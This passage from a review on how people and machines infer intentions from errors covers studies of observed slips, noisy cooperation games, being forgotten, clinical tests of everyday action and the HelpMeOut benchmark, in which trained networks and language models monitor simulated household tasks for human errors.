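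Cardellicchio and colleagues suggest that inhibition fell because the movement did not match what the observer's motor system had predicted. They point out that inhibition increases when people stop a movement of their own, so it should have increased here too if observers simply reproduced the actor's error in their own motor system. They attribute the delay for the cut rope to more abstract reasoning about whether the knot was still possible.

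The result suggests that observers process an actor's error differently from a failure of the materials, although the two pictures also look different. It does not separate a slip from a planning mistake. The researchers call the wrong loop an execution error, but an actor who misremembered how to tie the knot would make the same loop on purpose.

van Elk, Bousardt and colleagues (2012), in *Using Goal- and Grip-Related Information for Understanding the Correctness of Other’s Actions*, compared two errors in the use of everyday objects. In their pictures, an actor sat in front of a pair such as a bubble blower and a bottle of soap. The actor first picked up either the right object (the blower) or the wrong one, and held it by either the right part or the wrong part. All four combinations were equally common. The researchers tested 19 people and analysed the recordings of 14, because the others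 had too few usable trials.

Brain responses to wrong and right objects began to differ 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. For wrong and right grips, the difference began at 360 milliseconds. The wrong object had a stronger effect at first, and the wrong grip had a stronger effect towards the end of the one-second analysis period. The researchers interpret the early response as a shift of attention to the other object or part, and the late one as the detection of a grip that does not suit the object.

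The study therefore separates two types of error by which part of the action is wrong. Van Elk and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may be that a wrong object is easier to see. They also call picking up the wrong object a goal error, but it is only an error if the actor wants to blow bubbles. Someone who wanted to put the soap away would sensibly pick up the bottle. The participants had no reason to consider this, because the researchers asked them whether the object was correct, not what it was for.

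### A partner's error

An observer may also react more strongly to an error that affects them. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (Musco, Sacheli and colleagues, 2025), 24 people lay in a brain scanner and took turns with a partner to play musical notes. They believed, to varying degrees, that their partner was a person they had just met in some rounds and a computer in others. The screen showed either a human hand or a machine with pistons, but the same program produced all the partner's responses. In some rounds the pair had to complete a two-note melody together, and the participant lost a point if the partner played a wrong note. In other rounds each had a separate note to play, and the partner's note did not matter. The partner played a wrong note half the time.

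Participants took longer to play their own note after a partner's error. The delay was about 9 per cent of their average response time when the two shared a goal and 4 per cent when they did not. It was similar for human and computer partners. One proposed explanation is that people begin to prepare the note that the partner should have played. In this experiment a coloured cue had already shown them which note that was, so they did not have to infer what the partner was trying to do.

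Musco and colleagues also trained a program to tell from brain activity whether the human or the computer had made an error. The program was right for 71 per cent of the images when the goal was shared and 58 per cent when it was not, and only the first result was significantly better than chance. The researchers conclude that brain activity carried this information only when the goal was shared. But with two images from each of 24 people, the program classified 34 of 48 images correctly with a shared goal and 28 of 48 without one, which is weak evidence that the conditions differ.

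All the partner's errors were wrong notes, so the experiment cannot show whether people react differently to different types of error. Half of the partner's notes were wrong, so errors were not rare, but they still went against what the cue had led people to expect. The same unexpected note caused a longer delay when the goal was shared and the participant lost a point, so the delay does not depend only on how unexpected the note was.

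### Games in which moves go wrong by accident

Retaliation can show what an observer thinks the other person intended, especially in a game where a hostile move may be an accident. A delay or a dip in voltage does not show this. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate, which takes 2 points from the player and gives the partner more than 2, or to defect, which leaves both scores unchanged. The computer changes each choice into its opposite with probability 1/8. After every round there is a 7/8 chance of another one with the same partner.

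Players who see only the actual moves have to work out whether a defection was intended. Suppose a player thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the partner always tries to cooperate and a 10 per cent chance that the partner is hostile and always tries to defect. A defection is seven times as likely from a hostile partner, so one defection raises the probability of hostility from 10 to 44 per cent, and a second raises it to 84 per cent. It can make sense to overlook the first defection and retaliate after the second, if continued cooperation is worth the risk.

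The same researchers had studied games of this kind in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012). The title refers to leniency (not retaliating after a partner's first defection) and forgiveness (trying to cooperate again after retaliating). Rand and colleagues report that 72 people played with a benefit of 3 points and 90 with a benefit of 8, and that those with the higher benefit cooperated substantially more. Many strategies depended on more than the previous round.

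In the 2015 experiment, 84 new players could see both what their partner had intended and what the partner had actually done. They cooperated significantly more than players who saw only the actual moves, and about as much as players in games without accidents. They did not become more lenient, but relied more on simple strategies that looked back one round at most. Rand and colleagues infer that many players in the earlier games had looked further back to work out their partner's intentions. This is indirect evidence that people consider the possibility of error without being asked to.

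More than two thirds of the players who could see intentions used strategies that ignored the actual moves. Some of the others also responded to what had happened, in one of two ways:

| Partner's intention | Actual move | Players who follow intentions | "Punitive" players | "Tolerant" players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Retaliate | Cooperate |
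| Defect | Cooperate | Retaliate | Retaliate | Cooperate |
| Defect | Defect | Retaliate | Retaliate | Retaliate |

About 15 per cent of players were punitive when the benefit was 3 points, and about 19 per cent were tolerant when it was 8. These estimates come from groups of 44 and 40 people, so each represents only seven or eight players. Still, the punitive players knew that their partner had meant to cooperate and retaliated anyway, so retaliation is not a direct measure of what someone has inferred. These players were not necessarily vindictive, because a player who expects others to respond to actual moves may do best to respond to them too.

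Outside the laboratory, people usually learn what someone intended from what that person says. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players send a message stating their intended move. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least once. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating paid well and reduced it when cooperating paid less.

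A claim of this kind is useful evidence only if hostile players make it less often than friendly ones. If friendly players always said that they meant to cooperate, and hostile players said so half of the time, then after a single defection the message would lower the probability that the partner is hostile from 44 to 28 per cent.

These games separate intended moves from accidental ones, but they include only one kind of accident. The computer changes friendly and hostile moves equally often, so unlike lapses of memory, these accidents don't depend on what the player cares about.

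### Being forgotten

In *On Being Forgotten*, Ray, Gomillion and colleagues (2019) asked 56 students at a British university to keep a two-week diary of every time someone forgot something about them. The students reported 461 incidents, about eight each. In almost half, the other person had forgotten a personal detail such as a name or a subject of study. Others had forgotten a past conversation or a promise. Some had called the student by someone else's name, which could equally be a slip.

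After each incident, the students rated how important they felt to the person who had forgotten, on a scale from 1 (much less than before) to 7 (much more than before), with 4 meaning no change. The average was 3.73, a slight decrease. They also felt a little less close to the person, but they did not report a significant change in how close they thought the person felt to them. The diary therefore does not show that they usually took forgetting as a sign of coldness.

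The students also explained why the other person had forgotten. In more than three quarters of the incidents, they gave an explanation that did not reflect badly on the relationship:

| Explanation | Incidents | Average change in felt importance |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, such as meeting too many new people | 286 | −0.11 |
| The person's character, such as never listening | 73 | −0.26 |
| The student, the information or the relationship did not matter enough | 91 | −0.67 |

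An excuse reduced the loss of felt importance but did not remove it. When Ray and colleagues left out the incidents that students blamed on the relationship, the average was still 3.84, significantly below 4. This small remaining effect is less certain than it looks because the test treated the 334 incidents as independent, although they came from at most 56 people. The students also came up with the excuses themselves, and those who already felt valued may have found it easier to think of one. In that case, the excuse would not be what protected the feeling.

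An experiment gave clearer evidence that forgetting causes the change. Each participant had a fairly intimate conversation with a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. Both then wrote down what they remembered and rated each other, and the researchers unexpectedly had them swap answers. The stranger's ratings were always moderately positive, but in the written answer the stranger appeared to remember the conversation either well or hardly at all. Among the 44 people in the analysis, those the stranger had forgotten now thought the conversation had mattered less to the stranger, and liked the stranger less. Those the stranger had remembered did not change their minds significantly on either point.

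This experiment did not vary the excuse, but Ray and colleagues did in two further experiments, in which people judged depictions of someone forgetting another person. They report further evidence that the explanation for the lapse mattered, and that how close the two people were beforehand made no detectable difference.

### Forgetting as evidence of priorities

In the University of Aberdeen's project description, *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, Ray calls it reasonable to infer that something was unimportant to the person who forgot it, because people remember things better when they give them more care and attention. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a lapse depends on how much the person cares, whereas the probability of a random slip does not.

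Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that a friend cares about having lunch with you. Friends who care forget such a lunch 5 per cent of the time, and friends who do not care forget it 20 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) If your friend forgets, the probability that they care falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20} = 0.50$$

Now suppose that your friend remembers the lunch but types "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday" in a message, and that friends who care and friends who don't both do this 2 per cent of the time. Because the slip is equally common in both groups, the probability that your friend cares stays at 80 per cent. If people check a message more carefully when the lunch matters to them, the typing error is also evidence that your friend doesn't care, though probably weaker evidence than forgetting.

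A lapse can therefore lower the observer's estimate of how much the person values a goal without changing which goal the observer infers. If the woman at the shed has forgotten the key, she may still want the lawnmower, but the man at the fence has some reason to think that mowing is not her top priority. He would have less reason to think so if she had taken a wrong step by accident.

An excuse works by making forgetting more likely even for someone who cares. Suppose you learn that your friend was up all night with a sick child, and that on such a day people forget the lunch 50 per cent of the time if they care and 60 per cent if they do not. The probability that your friend cares is then 77 per cent, almost back to 80. An excuse removes the inference only if it makes forgetting equally likely in both cases. This is consistent with the diary study, where excuses had only a partial effect,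 although the students may also have doubted their own excuses, or felt hurt without drawing any conclusion.

The same figures can explain why being remembered made so little difference in the experiment. Most friends remember a lunch whether they care or not, so remembering raises the probability that they care from 80 to only 83 per cent. Remembering should be stronger evidence of caring when people would normally forget. In *Deliberate Memory Display Can Enhance Conveyed Value*, Pintea and Ray used simulated job interviews and first meetings to study people who deliberately show that they remember something about another person. They conclude that doing this can help show that one values the other person. If people often do it without caring, an observer should give it less weight, just as a player should give less weight to a partner's claim to have meant well.

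## Records of the errors people make

The calculations so far used invented error rates, such as a 10 per cent chance that the woman at the shed had neglected the key. Records of real behaviour could replace some of these guesses, but only if the people keeping them knew what each person meant to do. Some researchers learn this by asking people to talk while they act. Others set the task, so they already know the goal.

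### Players who think aloud

A person who keeps pushing the same object in an unfamiliar game may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a wrong belief about the rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, an October 2026 study of puzzle games, uses this example to show that actions alone are ambiguous. The researchers paid people to play games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles on coloured grids with no stated rules or goals, and to say everything that went through their minds. After about ten seconds of silence, an on-screen message reminded them to keep talking. The analysis covers 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions.

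One player clicked just outside a button, saw nothing happen, and moved the pointer slightly. The commentary let the researchers compare the click with what the player was trying to do. Without it, they could have read the first click as a test of whether that spot did anything.

The researchers recorded three kinds of error. A wrong conclusion is a belief about the rules that the player has accepted and that conflicts with how the game works. A guess the player is still testing does not count. A failed attempt is one that does not reach a goal or subgoal the player had made explicit. An execution error, or slip, is an input that differs from the one the player intended. They counted an error as corrected only if the player later dealt with that same belief, plan or input.

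For comparison, they applied the same scheme to 119 completed games by language-model agents, using the agents' written reasoning. The agents were Claude and GPT models working inside harnesses, software that helps a model store what it has seen, test rules and plan.

| Kind of error | People | Corrected | Language-model agents | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion about the rules | 15 | 11 (73%) | 593 | 451 (76%) |
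| Failed attempt at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 | 916 (91%) | 822 | 728 (89%) |
| Execution error | 136 | 134 (99%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Fifteen cases are too few to establish that people correct wrong clicks more often than wrong conclusions. The true correction rate for wrong conclusions could plausibly be anywhere from just under a half to about nine in ten. A difference would make sense, because a click that does nothing is obvious at once, while a wrong conclusion can go unnoticed as long as the player's moves happen to work.

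All the correction rates are also likely to be higher than in everyday life. The analysis left out games that people gave up or failed to finish within the hour, and a player who never recovers from a serious error does not finish. A slip that nobody mentions or repairs also leaves little trace in the record, so the 99 per cent correction rate for execution errors may partly reflect how easy corrected slips are to find.

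People and agents made almost the same number of failed attempts, about seven per game. The agents recorded about five wrong conclusions per game, and people only one in every ten games. The researchers think this may be partly because the agents' notes and code turn beliefs into explicit claims that can be checked, whereas people do not voice every change of mind. If so, even a listener who hears a running commentary misses many of a person's false beliefs. The agents' seven execution errors are harder to interpret, because a program that sends its moves as commands cannot physically miss a button. The researchers also do not give the number of actions in these 119 games, so the error rate per action cannot be calculated.

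The records also contain many actions that an observer could mistake for errors. The researchers labelled 9 per cent of the players' actions as serving only to gather information, and another 28 per cent as serving both to gather information and to pursue a goal. In about two fifths of the actions that gathered information, players were exploring something unfamiliar without any particular hypothesis. In one game, a player clicked repeatedly without understanding how to move objects along a track, and then discovered that the arrow keys controlled them. An observer who expected every action to advance the goal would have to attribute such clicks to noise or to a different goal. On 57 occasions, a player had not yet worked out the goal of the level, and on 21 of these the player had no candidate in mind. At such moments, an observer should infer that the person is trying to find out what to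 aim for.

### One execution error in a thousand actions

The 136 execution errors amount to about 0.1 per cent of the puzzle players' actions. The slip rate that best matched people's goal judgements in the 2021 animations was 5 per cent. At that rate, the players would have made more than 6,800 execution errors.

Such a difference would change what an observer infers. If the slip rate on the lawn were 0.001 instead of 0.05, a single step would favour the goal that requires it by a factor of about 3,000 instead of 57. At the lower rate, the odds after the woman's step towards the shed and back would be about 97 to 3 in favour of neglect, instead of 58 to 42 in favour of a slip.

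These figures don't show that people overestimate how often others slip, because the 5 per cent is a setting in a model of observers and has to account for any odd behaviour that the rest of the model can't explain. The viewers also had reason to expect errors, since they were watching animations designed to contain them. The puzzle players had a different task, choosing among a few keys and clicks. They were told to put detailed commentary ahead of speed, which may have made them more careful. They may also have corrected some slips without mentioning them, and any slips in unfinished games are missing. The researchers checked samples of their other labels and found 97 of 100 correct in one case and all 30 in another, but they report no such check of the error labels.

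The failed attempts cannot show how often people make planning mistakes either. In one game, a player planned to position an orange object before moving a yellow one, then discovered that moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. The plan was sound given what the player knew, so it failed because of a false belief about the game rather than a planning mistake. Other failed attempts may have been experiments that did not work. The scheme has no class for lapses, so a forgotten step would be recorded as a failed attempt, if it was recorded at all.

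No single error rate would suit every situation. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason associates slips and lapses with routine tasks in familiar surroundings, and knowledge-based mistakes with new situations. This fits the results from the set of puzzles with unknown rules, which produced many failed attempts and few slips. Rates also vary between places and people. Reason mentions British studies in which a few railway signals accounted for a very large share of the times drivers passed a signal at danger, so an observer would learn a lot from knowing which signal a driver was approaching. He also reports that most slips and lapses are more frequent among younger people, perhaps because people rely more on lists and calendars as they age. The exception is failing to recall something one knows, such as a name.

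### Clinical tests of everyday action

Making toast is closer to the situations in which an observer would need to recognise a lapse. *Instruction Manual for the Naturalistic Action Test* (Schwartz, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2001) describes a test for people with stroke, brain injury or dementia. The person makes a slice of toast and a cup of instant coffee, wraps a present, and packs a child's lunchbox and schoolbag, ringing a bell after each. The person repeats the instructions before every task, so the examiner knows the goal.

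The examiner records which steps the person completes and whether they make any of a set list of overt errors, such as buttering the bread before toasting it or cutting the wrapping paper with pruning scissors. An overt error counts even if the person corrects it.

Even when the goal is known, some scoring rules require the examiner to judge what the person is doing at that moment. Closing the gift box before the gift is inside normally counts as an error, but not if the person seems to be checking whether the wrapping paper fits and then puts the gift in. Trying the lid on an empty thermos flask becomes an error only when the person lets go of the lid. Forgetting the bell counts as an error once the person has finished the lunchbox and touches something that belongs to the schoolbag task. The instructions fix this part of the order, so the examiner can record the omission without waiting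 for the end of the task.

Schwartz and colleagues report results for 100 patients with stroke or brain injury and 28 people without neurological illness. The patients made 4.3 overt errors on average and the comparison group 0.43. The test has 20 scored steps, so the patients made about one overt error every five steps and the comparison group about one every 47. These figures are only rough guides to a slip rate, because a step such as buttering toast involves many movements and the test's error list leaves out many kinds of error. When Giovannetti rescored 46 patients from video with a longer list, she recorded about twice as many errors.

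That longer list, the test's *Scoring sheet* for a comprehensive error score, has ten types of error. Some of the definitions use similarity, as an observer might. Using a related object instead of the right one is a substitution. A bizarre replacement is an "action addition", a category for actions that the scorer cannot readily interpret as a step in the task. Raw counts can mislead, because the sheet lists 35 steps that a person could omit but only 16 ways to handle an object wrongly, so a person equally prone to both would omit more steps. Schwartz and colleagues recommend dividing the number of errors of each type by the number of chances to make them. An observer also needs such rates, because the likelihood depends on how often people omit a step when they have the chance.

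Published rates are usually shares of all errors. Wang and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies of 130 people with stroke, brain injury or dementia, and adjusted them slightly for the test of machine observers they were building. Omissions made up 44 per cent of all errors and wrong actions 56 per cent. The largest type of wrong action in their scheme, doing steps in the wrong order, made up only about 12 per cent of all errors, which fits Reason's claim that omissions are the most frequent type. However, the ranking depends on how finely one divides the wrong actions, and the figures come from patients. The 44 per cent is also a share of errors, not the chance that a patient will leave out a given step.

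People can also omit a step because they didn't notice an object, which is not a lapse. After a stroke, some people pay little attention to one side of the space around them. Patients with damage to the right side of the brain used a larger share of the objects on their right than of those on their left, by an average of 13 percentage points. Someone who doesn't butter their toast may have forgotten to do it or may not have noticed the butter.

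### Fading goals and poor control

If all errors had a common cause, an observer could describe a person by a single error rate. Researchers considered this possibility early on. In *Naturalistic action impairments in dementia*, Giovannetti, Libon and colleagues tested 51 people with dementia and listed three explanations others had proposed for errors in everyday tasks: poor planning and control, loss of knowledge about objects, and a general shortage of mental resources. In her doctoral dissertation of the same title, Giovannetti found strikingly similar patterns of error across the groups she compared, and took this as support for a general shortage.

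Researchers later proposed separate causes for omissions and commission errors, which are wrong actions of any kind. *A case for characterizing declarative memory commission errors in healthy aging* describes how this "omission-commission model" arose as an alternative to the resource theory, to better account for the different errors that different groups of patients make. According to a review, *Mild cognitive impairment history and current procedures in low- and middle-income countries*, studies link omissions to poor memory and general mental decline, and wrong actions to weak executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. The two kinds of error may therefore be uncorrelated.

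In 2021, Giovannetti and other neuropsychologists set out a goal-control account of both omitted steps and wrong actions. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, people omit steps because the goals for those steps are weak or fade during the task, and they do the wrong thing because they fail to suppress competing goals. Control is especially likely to fail when a person has finished one part of a task and is about to start the next.

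Two later studies fit this account. In *Understanding the Impact of Mild Episodic Memory Difficulties*, Tassoni, Cutrone and colleagues (2024) found that older adults with slightly impaired memory for events became less precise towards the end of a task, as one would expect if their goals were fading early. *Assessing everyday action in young adult athletes using the Virtual Kitchen Challenge* reports that the athletes' performance in a computerised kitchen depended on memory while the tasks were new and on executive function after practice. These correlations support the idea that memory and control contribute separately, but they do not show that a faded goal caused any particular missing step, and Tassoni and colleagues measured imprecision rather than omission.

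If the account is right, an observer should allow for different errors in different people. In the example of the finished cup of coffee without milk, the earlier estimate of a 91 per cent chance that the person wanted black coffee assumed that people forget the milk one time in ten. If the observer knows that this person has a poor memory and forgets it half the time, the chance is only 67 per cent. For someone with a good memory but poor control, the observer should keep the 91 per cent, but be readier to discount a wrong object in the person's hand. The pace of the task may also help, since the review of mild cognitive impairment suggests that omissions can shorten a task, while wrong actions can lengthen it because the person repeats a step or takes longer to decide.

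An observer also has to consider whether the person has noticed the error. Giovannetti found that people were more aware of using the wrong object than of leaving out a step or doing steps in the wrong order. If someone puts the wrong lid on a jar and carries on, that is some evidence that they meant to. Carrying on after leaving out the milk is weaker evidence of intent, because people often don't realise they have forgotten a step.

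The standard test misses some small slips, such as when a hand reaches towards the wrong object but stops before taking it. Mckniff, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Inefficiencies in Everyday Tasks are Significantly More Frequent*, scored inefficient reaches, touches and extra movements in 89 older adults, 15 of whom had mild cognitive impairment. People with this condition usually do about as well as others on the standard score, so the researchers looked at these smaller movements and found more of them in the impaired group. An observer who sees only completed actions would therefore underestimate how often such people start to go wrong. A reach that stops halfway also shows that the person has corrected the error, which a completed action alone cannot show.

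### Agreement among trained analysts

In the clinical test, scorers agree closely about which errors occurred. Schwartz and colleagues compared a fairly inexperienced clinician, who scored 20 patients in the room, with an experienced one, who scored them from video. For a typical error on the list, the two agreed for 98 per cent of patients on whether it had occurred. But both knew the task, worked from written rules for each error, and did not have to say what had caused it.

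Causes are harder. Studies of medication errors usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

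In *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions*, two junior researchers independently assigned causes to 992 reported incidents. They agreed on 73.5 per cent, with a kappa of 0.62, which implies they would have agreed on about 30 per cent by chance. They then reached a consensus on every incident, but this does not show that the consensus was correct.

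Their categories don't match the division into slips, lapses and mistakes. "Verification errors" include choosing the wrong box in an electronic record, which is probably a slip, and carrying over a wrong dose, which could be a slip or the result of a false belief. "Intervention errors" include leaving out the check of a patient's medicines altogether, which could be a lapse if the person forgot or a violation if they decided not to do it.

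Raters seem to do better when they only have to describe the outward form of an error. In *Can nonclinicians classify medication discrepancies as accurately as clinical pharmacists?*, trained research assistants sorted 945 discrepancies by type. Their agreement with a pharmacist was 0.81 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. It was 0.86 for omissions and 0.83 for commissions, but only 0.31 for "other", where the assistants classified some cases as omissions that the pharmacist did not. The gap between 0.81 and 0.62 is only weak evidence that causes are harder to see than missing drugs, because the two studies used different raters, training and cases.

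In *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, two pharmacists with access to medical records agreed well even about mechanisms. They first judged whether the technology had played a part in each of 231 prescribing errors, with a kappa of 0.79. They then sorted the 63 errors that both had called technology-related by mechanism, with a kappa of 0.80. Limiting the second step to those 63 removed some of the most doubtful cases.

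In one of their disagreements, a prescription had the wrong dose because someone had entered the wrong patient weight. One reviewer took this for an error in entering the order, but a closer look showed that the person had correctly copied the weight from outdated emergency department notes. The apparent slip was a sound action based on a false belief. If both reviewers had looked only at the prescription, they might have agreed that it was a slip.

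Raters in these three studies did not sort errors into slips, lapses and mistakes under those names, so the kappa values are only indirect evidence of how well analysts could do it. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* comes closer to Reason's scheme. Software finds orders that a clinician has withdrawn and then placed again with a change, such as for a different patient. Researchers then interview the clinician to separate planning errors, in which the intended action was wrong, from execution errors, in which the clinician planned the right action but carried it out wrongly. The prompt correction shows that something went wrong, and the interview supplies the intention, which the order alone does not show. The method cannot find errors that the clinician never noticed, which probably include many orders based on a false belief.

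## Tests of machines that watch for errors

A machine that helps someone at home cannot interview them after every task, so it has to judge from their actions whether they are making a mistake. HelpMeOut, the source of the earlier formula for omitted subgoals, is a set of 20,000 simulated episodes for testing this ability. Wang and colleagues based the episodes on 50 household tasks, such as making toast and coffee, wrapping a book or taking a pill. The simulated person makes at least one error in 12,000 episodes and none in the other 8,000. Each episode with an error comes with a correct version of the same task.

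The program under test, called a monitor, receives the name of the task, a description of the room and a list of the actions so far. After each action, it estimates the probability that an error has just occurred and the probability that each of nine kinds of error has occurred by then. Because the actions come as text, the monitor does not have to recognise them from video.

### How HelpMeOut produces an error

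A planning program first writes a correct list of actions, divided into blocks that each achieve one subgoal, such as toasting the bread. A second program then goes through the blocks in order. It deletes a block if the activation of its subgoal, calculated with the earlier formula, is below 0.30. Otherwise, it inserts a wrong action with probability 0.12. It picks the kind of wrong action at random from those the scene allows, using weights based on clinical records. For example, a fork can replace a spoon only if there is a fork in the room.

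With the published settings, this rule would delete the first subgoal 4 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent, the third 47 per cent and the fourth 71 per cent. A task with four subgoals would then have 1.4 omissions on average. The released episodes have fewer errors, with 1.07 of any kind per faulty episode, partly because the program rejects deletions that would make the remaining actions impossible. Wang and colleagues also selected the episodes from a larger pool to bring the share of each kind of error close to the clinical figures. A monitor trained on these episodes can learn those shares, but not how often a real person forgets the fourth subgoal.

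The planning program shuffles the subgoals wherever the task allows, so a missing step may still come later. Every episode therefore ends with the person declaring the whole task finished, so that a monitor can confirm that a missing step was omitted.

### Nine categories and three kinds of error

Wang and colleagues group their categories by whether the error disrupts the progress of the task or the current action. The table matches each category to the closest of Reason's error types and lists other explanations that would fit the same actions.

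| Category | Example | Closest match | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never stirring the coffee | Lapse | Planning mistake or violation |
| Anticipation | Storing an item before preparing it | Lapse | Planning mistake |
| Sequence | Buttering bread before toasting it | Slip | Planning mistake |
| Perseveration | Adding sugar again after buttering the toast | Lapse | Slip, or a wish for sweeter coffee |
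| Object substitution | Using jam instead of butter | Slip | False belief, or a preference for jam |
| Tool substitution | Stirring with a fork | Slip | Making do without a clean spoon |
| Action addition | Putting an unrelated item in the lunchbox | Slip | Another goal |
| Capture | Doing the right thing to an unrelated object | Slip | Another goal |
| Spatial misreach | Opening an irrelevant cupboard and leaving empty-handed | Slip | Lapse or false belief |

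No category represents a planning mistake, because the generator produces errors only by letting a subgoal fade or letting a wrong action through. Errors in several categories can also have more than one cause. A person who opens the wrong cupboard and takes nothing may have gone there by accident, may have forgotten what they came for, like Reason's person at the open refrigerator, or may have believed the cups were inside.

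In HelpMeOut, "capture" means performing an action the task requires, but on an unrelated object. This is closer to what Norman calls a description error, such as throwing a T-shirt in the toilet, than to what he calls a capture error.

Two experts, one in neuropsychology and one in nursing care, reviewed 24 episodes together without seeing the labels. They found 10 of the 12 generated errors plausible but chose the generator's category for only 8 of them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a monitor could be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

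### Four measures

The first measure is how well a monitor separates faulty episodes from correct ones. Each episode's score is the highest error probability the monitor gave at any step. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty episode scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The next measure shows how well the machine locates errors. At any alarm threshold, precision is the share of alarms that fall on a step where an error first becomes visible, and recall is the share of such steps that set off an alarm. A late alarm therefore counts as false. The measure averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing scores about 0.03, because few steps contain a new error.

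To measure timing, Wang and colleagues treat the first step at which the error probability reaches 0.5 as the alarm and record whether it comes early, on target, late or never. They also count the correct episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm.

The last measure is how well the monitor names the kind of error. For each category they compute

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

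and average the nine results. Naming any category in a correct episode lowers the score. None of these scores is a percentage of correct answers, so 0.748 for locating errors does not mean that people found three errors in four.

### People, trained monitors and language models

Running a language model after every action is expensive, so Wang and colleagues tested people and language models on only 60 episodes, half of them faulty. They ran the other monitors on 500 episodes and scored them again on the same 60. The table shows the results for those 60 episodes.

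| | Faulty or correct | Locating the error | Naming its kind | First alarm on target | Alarms in correct episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.967 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 73% | 17% |
| Best learned monitor | 0.683 | 0.423 | 0.490 | 23% | 7% |
| Re-planner | 0.871 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0% | 64% |
| Language models (range) | 0.500–0.718 | 0.027–0.325 | 0.086–0.519 | 0–50% | 0–77% |

The best learned monitor is a neural network that takes as input each action and the state of the objects before it. It was trained on 17,478 episodes from the same generator. On the full 500 test episodes it scored 0.778, 0.656 and 0.542 on the three main measures. The smaller set was probably harder for it. Omissions, which this monitor handles fairly well, make up 44 per cent of the faulty episodes in the full set, but the smaller set contains only three or four examples of each category. Comparing the human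 score of 0.748 with the monitor's 0.656 would therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

HelpMeOut's annotators did well at naming errors, although viewers of the 2021 animations had rarely recognised action mistakes. The two studies used different tasks and measures. HelpMeOut's annotators also had a list of categories based on what an error looks like, so they could recognise a repeated step without deciding whether the person had forgotten already doing it.

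The language models were not trained on these episodes. They were told to assume that each action was correct unless there was clear evidence of an error, and to accept roundabout ways of doing things. The larger models, which reasoned before answering, gave the most on-target alarms, between 42 and 50 per cent. Two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, located errors before the end of the task about as well as the trained monitor. But the larger models also raised alarms in 30 to 77 per cent of correct episodes and were poor at confirming omissions at the end. Without reasoning, several models gave almost every step an error probability near zero.

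The test's 60 episodes are too few to rank the language models. The test also left out the strongest models available in October 2026, so it may understate what current models can do. It is still good evidence that the tested models did worse than people at separating episodes and locating errors, because the upper ends of their confidence intervals were below the human scores on both measures.

Noticing an error and naming one did not always go together in machines either. Two simpler neural networks almost never raised an alarm before the end of a task, but by the last step they had named some kind of error in all 188 correct test episodes.

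### A longer plan is not always an error

The re-planner works most like the inverse-planning models in earlier sections. It has the formal requirements of the task and the same planning program that wrote the correct episodes. As long as the person follows its plan, it stays silent. When they do something else, it makes a new plan from the new situation and compares the two. If the new plan is $\Delta$ steps longer than what should have remained of the old one, the error probability is

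$$p = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 1}$$

Suppose the plan has nine actions left and the person puts the mug down on a shelf instead of doing the next one. Eight actions should now remain. If finishing the task still takes nine, $\Delta$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.5. That is enough for an alarm, so one extra step counts as an error.

On the full test set, this rule set off alarms in 62 per cent of the correct episodes. Wang and colleagues point out that people's correct ways of doing a task are not always the shortest. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of an error. The re-planner sets off an alarm in 90 per cent of episodes that contain an error. If one episode in five contains an error, an alarm at some point in an episode increases the probability of an error only from 20 to 27 per cent.

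The system's high score for separating faulty from correct episodes comes mostly from a final check of whether the finished task meets the requirements. Without that check, the score falls from 0.887 to 0.669.

Uncertainty about the goal probably adds to the false alarms, because sensible actions can look like errors when the observer is wrong about what the person is aiming for. The re-planner is given the goal that some toast should end up on some plate, but not which plate the person will choose. A second version that was given the exact final state raised alarms in 33 per cent of correct episodes. The drop is large, although the comparison is not exact because the two versions ran out of time on different episodes.

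### Wrong objects and wrong tools

The best learned monitor did much better on some kinds of error than on others:

| Category | Test episodes | First alarm on target | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial misreach | 23 | 83% | 4% |
| Sequence | 38 | 74% | 26% |
| Omission | 137 | 58% | 41% |
| Perseveration | 26 | 42% | 54% |
| Anticipation | 17 | 29% | 47% |
| Capture | 23 | 13% | 70% |
| Action addition | 9 | 11% | 89% |
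| Object substitution | 30 | 0% | 87% |
| Tool substitution | 9 | 0% | 89% |

Its scores for separating faulty from correct episodes were 0.522 for object substitutions and 0.501 for tool substitutions, both close to guessing. Spreading jam on toast doesn't stand out in the list of actions the way a trip to an irrelevant cupboard does, because using jam is an error only if the task calls for butter.

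The monitor has to infer this from the words "making toast and coffee", with no mention of butter. That makes the test harder, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the monitor could have learned what each task usually requires from the training set, which contained thousands of episodes of the same 50 tasks.

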